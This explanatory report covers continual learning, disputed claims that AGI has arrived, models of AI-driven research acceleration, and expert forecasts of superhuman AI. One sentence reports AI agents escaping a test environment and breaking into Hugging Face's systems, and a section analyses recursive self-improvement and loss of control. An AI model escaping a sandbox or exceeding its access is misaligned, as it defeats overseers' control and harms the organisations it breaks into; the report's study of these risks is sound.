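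Two replies to Patel's June essay describe how retraining might work. A co-author of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, imagined developers adding a round of training every week, and later every day, with more and more data from real jobs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this could resemble human learning quite closely, because people adjust when they notice that something went well or badly, and reinforcement learning can do the same. He thought that models judged their own work less reliably than people do and needed more examples to learn the same lesson, but he saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problem, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product.

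The shortage of examples may be the hardest part. An editor who gets five useful comments every working day receives only about 600 in six months. A company can collect far more by pooling data from all its customers. That would teach a model to edit better in general, but it would not teach the model what one host finds funny. To learn that, the system needs either notes or a separate set of weight changes for each customer, trained on that customer's few hundred comments.

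Patel expects gradual progress. In his December update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compared continual learning to learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He predicted that AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

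A long trial in real jobs could settle much of this. One copy of a model would keep only notes, another would also receive weekly weight updates, and new human employees would do the same work. The underlying model would have to stay the same, since a newly released one might do better for other reasons. If the copy with notes kept improving for six months and matched the employees, memory would adequately replace learning in those jobs. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the retrained copy went on improving without losing old skills, frequent retraining would be enough. If both levelled off well below the employees, Patel would be right about the delay, and Sutton's call for a different design would look much stronger.

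### Learning once for every copy

Learning from experience could matter more for machines than for people, because copies of a model might share what each had learned. Patel thinks that an AI able to learn on the job could become a superintelligence in practice, without any further advance in algorithms, because its copies would be learning nearly every job in the economy at once. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ computing operations. In 2025 he expected that developers would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes' worth, in a single training run. A model would very quickly become superhuman if it could learn as efficiently as a person with a similar amount of computation. The change would be slower if efficient learning needs much more computation per lesson.

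Sutton, who also expects digital minds to share knowledge, warns that combining it may be difficult, because something learned elsewhere could change or even destroy the mind that takes it in. Catastrophic forgetting is a milder form of the same danger, since weight changes that help one copy can damage what another has learned. Notes are much easier to combine, because software can put them all in one store. But if the store held notes from a million jobs, most would be irrelevant to any one job, and each copy would have to find the few that applied to its own.

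## Have combined systems already reached general intelligence?

Several scientists and executives have declared that general intelligence already exists, although released models don't keep learning on the job as people do. Most of the executives didn't define the term. When people did define it, their answer depended largely on the definition.

### The claims and their definitions

The most careful case that general intelligence has already been reached appeared in early 2026, in a comment in the journal *Nature*. Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* reports that the comment defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The comment notes that people have general intelligence even though nobody can do everything; a good lawyer, for example, may be unable to read music. It argues that language models should be judged by the same standard,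 and that critics who demand discoveries like Einstein's ask too much, because very few people make any. Its evidence includes unpublished mathematical problems that models have solved, and the finding that training on computer code also improves reasoning about other subjects.

People's generality lies partly in what they can learn over months or years. A lawyer, for example, could take music lessons. Released models are weakest at this kind of learning. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a short reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI's arrival rest on confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

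Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has twice claimed that AGI has been achieved. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, Fortune (2026) reports, but he noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He had in mind an app that becomes popular for a short time, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World (2026). This is an odd test of general intelligence, since luck plays a large part in which apps succeed and most intelligent people could not pass it. In September Huang announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, this time without defining the term. Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive, Fortune reports. That wouldn't make Huang wrong, but he does have one, since OpenAI trained Astra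 on Nvidia's chips.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered a definition of AGI in the spring. He expected it to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though with uneven abilities, and he thought OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way there. By September he was calling the definition "blurry". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he put particular weight on Astra's skill at operating a computer, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

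In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester concludes that Astra meets the criteria for AGI that Forrester had published a year earlier, because the model builds its own tools, learns within a session and can clarify a goal in conversation, though unreliably. But the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI requires competence only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which a system could achieve without being general in any ordinary sense.

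Forrester accuses critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, but others have lowered it. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car, and most of the field dropped the physical tasks when robotics fell behind. Agüera y Arcas goes furthest, telling Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything.

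### Is intelligence still what limits other fields?

The Riemann proof led to larger claims. Musk announced superintelligence without saying what he meant, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a four-step argument. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* sets it out.

1. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began to excel at the AIME, a mathematics competition for teenagers. The hardest AIME problems demand more raw intelligence than everyday engineering, programming or business.
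2. Models still could not do much of that everyday work, so something other than intelligence was holding them back. Over the next two years, researchers supplied missing knowledge and trained models to act as agents, and AI came close to solving coding.
3. The Riemann hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field.
4. AI therefore already has enough intelligence to outperform the best humans everywhere. What it still lacks is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

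Wang presented much of the argument as a warning about losing control, and Hindustan Times notes that Meta's best model ranks below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he was not advertising his own product.

He assumes that intellectual difficulty lies on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a harder problem is intelligent enough to solve all the easier ones. This is roughly true of people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It is much less true of models, as shown by Gemini's mistakes in elementary mathematics and Astra's on simple visual questions.

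The term "know-how" can also be stretched to cover whatever a model cannot do. A negotiator's sense of when the other side is bluffing is know-how, but most people would call it intelligence too. One way to test Wang's claim would be to give a model all the written guidance, software and client files that a tax adviser has, and compare its mistakes with the adviser's. If the model still did much worse, missing documents and connections would not explain the difference.

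Wang could be wrong about this and still be right about the practical outlook. If developers can supply what is missing in law or finance as fast as they did in coding, it hardly matters whether the systems are called general intelligence. But coding had automatic checks that were easy to run, and most work in law, finance and medicine lacks them.

### Why others think the claims are premature

Shane Legg said in September that it was too early to declare AGI achieved, CNA reports. The November results made him more confident that AGI was near, but Inc. Russia (2026) reports that he was still estimating when it would arrive. Under his test, a single ordinary failure disqualifies a system. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. The visual tests suggest that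 he was right.

ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, although the model had earned its most impressive scores on ARC Prize's games. Walsh explains that the games measure how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of human intelligence.

Marcus argues that a real AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide it through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's need for guidance is a good reason not to call it superhuman at mathematics when working alone. But it is not evidence against minimal AGI, because a typical person could not have proved the hypothesis with any amount of guidance.

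According to Free Press Journal (2026), Hassabis proposes a more demanding test, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Today's models can explain general relativity because they were trained on text about it, which the cut-off date would exclude. The test would be difficult to run because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training. A failure might therefore show only that the system had too little training data.

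Open problems in current physics offer a more practical version, because nobody can have read an answer that does not exist yet. Inc. Russia describes two attempts from November. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with Astra on an 83-page paper that proposes a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Nathaniel Craig used the same model to propose a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time, which physicists have tried to do for over 50 years. Physicists have not yet accepted either proposal, and both involved a person working with the model. If either proposal held up and the model had supplied the central idea, it would be closer to Einstein's achievement than the Riemann proof is, because Riemann had already stated what needed proving.

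### Checking systems against written criteria

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society found no generally accepted test. Some of the proposals are old tests of physical ability, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. Morris and colleagues consider the game insufficient because it often shows only how easy people are to fool.

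The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an unreleased model more capable than Astra and used Astra to formalise the result, so the proof doesn't count as Astra's discovery. Similarly, a company that owns an excellent model for mathematics, a good driving system and a capable robot has a general system only if something connects them and decides which to use.

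Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things that ordinary people or competent professionals do:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
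- Write short biographies without inventing anything.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and make a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human help. A system that did all seven ordinary tasks perfectly would still be one short of the number the bet requires. This supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the bet describe superintelligence rather than AGI, since most generally intelligent people would fail it badly.

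Current systems have made the most obvious progress on formal proofs, where AI has produced millions of lines of checked Lean code. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for video games, but most commercial games are much more complicated. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but even ignoring that, the Riemann proof does not satisfy the task about discoveries because Alpöge steered the work.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth up to ten points, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

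| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project's website listed no scores for newer models. Astra would probably gain points for reasoning and vision. Its score for storing memories would depend on whether notes stored outside the model count.

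Hendrycks and colleagues treat long context windows and search tools as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. Brockman disagrees. He told Stratechery that whether memories are in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt, and that scratchpads had worked far better than almost anyone expected. Brockman's approach is more reasonable for judging combined systems, because the question is what the whole system can do. But notes should count as memory only if they help the system learn. An agent that is no better at editing a podcast after six months of feedback should get no points for memory, however many notes it has saved.

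### How much of a whole job can AI do?

Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, proposed measuring machines by the share of paid jobs they could do. His employment test is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to using economic value as the threshold because it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Still, doing a job from start to finish is a useful test because it requires many abilities at once.

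According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages depend on how each test scores unfinished work, so they are not simply the shares of jobs that Astra can do. Suppose a job has ten equally important parts, and an agent gets each part right 72.6% of the time, independently. The agent would average 72.6% on a test that gives credit for each part, but only about 4% (0.726¹⁰) on one that counts only finished jobs.

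The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural designs, animations and small games. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. An almost finished project gets no credit. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A separate rating compares agents with one another, so the index can show improvement even when clients would still reject the work.

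The first results are over a year old and should not be taken as a measure of Astra, but they show how misleading exam scores can be. Leading models already did very well on written tests in many professional subjects, yet on this test they delivered corrupted files, left parts out or produced amateurish-looking work. A professional notices such faults by opening the file and looking at it. Astra's better computer skills should help it do the same, so a new result on this test would be better evidence about September's claims than another high exam score.

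### Can a system with large gaps surpass human intelligence?

Brockman, too, calls current models "very jagged". Much of this unevenness comes from training, since models improve fastest where developers have plenty of text or can check answers automatically, as in coding. Evolution and childhood gave people a different set of strengths. Our abilities are also uneven compared with a computer's, but we don't usually count it against human intelligence that nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers in a second.

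The gaps matter more when a task needs several abilities together. A tax adviser has to know the law, read the client's documents, do the sums and notice when the client has forgotten to mention a second house. Superhuman knowledge of the law can't make up for failing to notice the second house. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that a system could score 90% on their scale with no ability to store memories, which would make it like a brilliant person with amnesia.

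An average hides this, but no alternative is obviously correct. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5 would score zero overall because its score for storing memories is zero. Raising that score from zero to one would lift the total from 0% to 49%, although the system would be barely more useful. A long list of jobs, showing which ones the system can complete, would be easier to interpret than either formula.

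Gaps also limit how much work a system can speed up. Brockman said in the spring that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. If the AI does a share s of the work instantly and a person does the rest at the usual speed, the whole job gets done at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. That is 1.25 times for a share of 20%, 5 times for 80% and 100 times for 99%. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal. They matter even more for the premise that AI would surpass people by running as thousands of copies. If each copy needs a person for a fifth of the work, thousands of copies will need hundreds of people or more to keep them busy.

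On the other hand, many important results need only one exceptional ability, because people or ordinary software can do the rest. Claude did not have to understand office politics to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaFold cannot write a sentence, yet even Marcus calls it his favourite example of AI. Causing harm can also take only one exceptional ability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents were poor at folding towels, but they still got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

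Yudkowsky thinks the remaining gaps should reassure us even less. Mowshowitz quotes his comparison of the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same process might reach that level. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, whatever produced one exceptional ability may soon produce others. That is plausible for tasks with reliable tests, but evidence that such abilities transfer to other tasks is still mixed.

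Superhuman ability in some areas is therefore enough for some of the consequences people expect from superintelligence, but it doesn't amount to surpassing human intelligence in general, which no current system does. Whether today's systems are generally intelligent in a weaker sense depends partly on the definition. There is a good case that they meet the *Nature* comment's standard if "almost all" allows for weaknesses in vision and lasting learning, but they don't meet Legg's stricter test. A few hundred mathematicians could already use Claude's abilities across their whole subject, without further progress, but a company that wanted to replace its accounts department with unsupervised copies of Claude would have to wait until they stopped making errors like missing the second house.

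## Could combined systems speed up their own improvement?

The company might not have to wait long if AI systems could do the research needed to correct such errors. Many predictions that superhuman systems will arrive soon after human-level ones depend on this. A system that only matches people at most tasks can still lead to a better one if AI research is among those tasks, because copies of it can work on its successor, which can then work on the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

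In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. According to Dong in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they estimate that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Such a company now has a research staff of a few thousand.

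### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six phases. Suppose a team wants a model to notice when a client has left something out of a tax file.

1. Decide: The team judges whether the problem is worth the effort.
2. Design: Someone proposes a method, such as training the model on files with one fact removed.
3. Build: The team writes the code and creates the files.
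4. Run: It trains small models with and without the new files.
5. Analyse: It checks whether the model has learned to spot gaps or just to complain about every file.
6. Communicate: It reports the result to the people who decide what goes into the next large model.

Agents already do much of the work of building AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in January the company's researchers used agents mainly to write code. Agents have since taken on more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the text they produce. That fraction is a poor measure of how important planning is, because a decision that saves months of work may take one sentence.

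Running experiments also takes a great deal of computing time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments.

### A simple model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Let L be the amount of research labour. In a standard model from the economics of innovation, A grows each year by a fraction proportional to

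A^(−β) × L^λ.

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of them try the same ideas. The number β measures how quickly research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas.

When people do all the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does all of it and the amount of labour it supplies is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to

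A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and the first doubling of A takes a year. The second then takes about 10.4 months and the third about 9.1. In the model, infinitely many doublings occur in less than eight years. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and progress slows even with fully automated research.

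I. J. Good thought an explosion was certain, but in this model it depends on the ratio λ/β, called the return to research. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, the borderline for an explosion. Hinton and colleagues cite historical studies of three areas of AI research, whose central estimates of the ratio range from about 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if AI took over all the research and returns like these held, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

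### Why an explosion might fizzle out

The simple model assumes that research needs only labour. If it instead needs labour and computing time equally, and computing time stays fixed, research effort grows only with the square root of labour. This has the same effect as halving λ. In the accelerating example, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows.

The limit would be tighter if labour could not replace computing time at all, because a million researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for the same chips. One study tried to measure how far labour can replace computing time in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are scarce. When security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, researchers moved to other models and used about 85% of the freed computing power, evidently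 because they had other experiments waiting.

Better researchers might get more out of each experiment, and better models bring in money for more chips. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But that growth also requires factories, electricity and investors, so feedback through added computing power is slower than feedback through better software.

Even with plenty of chips, agents may speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and agents can improve only one, the cost cannot fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until agents can improve the other part too.

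The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrinks towards taking no time at all. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations in a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but the infinitely many doublings in the example would be impossible.

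### What the companies report

The most quoted evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic, which says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the company rated its work on a scale from 0, with no AI involvement, to 5, with no human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, AI was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no work at level 5, at which the AI would have to identify a problem itself, solve it and put the solution into use.

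The 26% is a share of the work, not an increase in speed. Even if Claude did that share instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The system therefore differs a good deal from a human intern, who could work alone for an afternoon and would learn from the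 experience. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and says its measurements are preliminary.

Anthropic's figures for code are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which may not be true now that Claude writes most of it. People also have to review the new code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has become the bottleneck.

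Surveys are no more reliable. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had already found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

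### When agents do the research alone

A better test of an automated researcher is to give it a research question and have an expert judge the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

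The agent did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas close to the researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The AI reviewers it consulted found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

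The agent had time and feedback but didn't use them well, so more time or better feedback would probably not have been enough. Using them well takes the kind of judgement that Kannegieter said tools could not supply. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had nearly all the same problems, so the first harness probably didn't cause them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some AI-written papers have done better in blind review. For example, one of three submitted to a workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. But blind review depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise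 only the successes.

Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Optimising something that people have already improved many times is harder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR let six models start from a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Human contributors spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed.

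*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to reach the high ones. Better robots can reach higher, so the important question is whether their reach increases faster than the remaining apples get harder to pick.

There is some evidence that research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. But a single decision is easier to judge than a six-day project, in which an agent also has to notice when an earlier decision was wrong.

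### How close is the feedback to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement", because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous improvement.

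The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one measure of capability. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer. That requires about 15% more research effort per point, and one point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

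For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If Claude has made researchers four times as productive since then, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

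The margin depends heavily on the return to research. Over the range that Hinton and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 13% per point at a return of 1.2 and about 8% at 1.9, where a gain of 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and if it is really twofold, the gain is only about 4% per point. Speeding up researchers also raises total research effort by less than the speedup, because experiments need computing time too. It is therefore reasonable, but far from certain, to conclude that the feedback is still too weak. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

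This doesn't contradict Hinton and colleagues' calculation, which concerns a future where AI does all the research. According to InfoCom's report on the paper, they too say that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

The pace of model improvement won't settle whether combined systems could speed up their own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. If companies share their improvements, feedback can become self-amplifying across the whole field even when it hasn't within any single company. The share of research spending that each company devotes to running AI systems that do research would be more useful evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues could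 not find that figure for any company.

### Faster at what?

Agents could also speed up AI research without producing a system that surpasses people generally. Software efficiency is relatively easy to measure, so agents may get very good at improving it while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and games but slower ones in messier work. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research is not sufficient for general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

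The argument is persuasive as long as agents mainly improve what they can score. If they found only cheaper ways to train the same kind of model, the tax adviser's software would cost less but might still miss the second house. But an agent trying to raise a test score might discover a more general method. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates a model's weights while people use it. That would address the main weakness of released models, and a narrow acceleration could then broaden very quickly.

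## When do forecasters expect superhuman general intelligence?

Forecasts of AI that surpasses the best people at nearly everything range from the next two years to the middle of the century. Many forecasters predict an earlier or easier milestone instead, such as AI that can replace a company's researchers, or AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Several moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

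### The report behind the November forecasts

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

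Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

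The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

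Eli Lifland and his coauthors all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median, the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

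### Dates for different events

The table also includes forecasts from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Forecast | Before the Riemann proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | No |
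| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | October 2026 | Superintelligence | About 50% by 2029 | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | Spring 2026 | AGI, as Hassabis defined it at Davos | Not this decade | Yes |
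| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years away | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | Possible by 2027 | Yes |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | AGI, including some robotics | 50% by 2031 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Yes |

Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his forecast from 50% after the Riemann proof and other results in November. Its wording could mean either before 2028 or by 2028, which differ by up to a year. He probably still means "by 2028", as CNA reported his September forecast. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, he had held the 50% forecast since 2011 because he expected computing power and the world's data to grow exponentially for decades.

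Some of the disagreement in the table is only about definitions. Legg expects full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI” by 2028*). If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Legg's 2028 forecast is therefore compatible with Marcus's view that AGI in the stricter sense won't arrive this decade.

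Marcus and Hassabis, however, disagree about when AGI will arrive, even though they defined it the same way in January. Hassabis then thought it was five to ten years away, and Marcus still agrees with that estimate. By May, Hassabis was suggesting about 2030, and Tom's Guide reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, partly because of progress with agents. Unless he has relaxed his definition since January, one of their forecasts will prove wrong by 2030.

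In the AI Impacts survey, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that small differences between surveys mean little.

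### Do these forecasts depend on combined systems?

The AI Futures Project's forecast clearly involves language models combined with other technologies. A superhuman AI researcher has to write code, run experiments and read the results, so it needs a harness and computing power as well as a model. It does not need a robot, but the Metaculus question requires some physical ability because it includes assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

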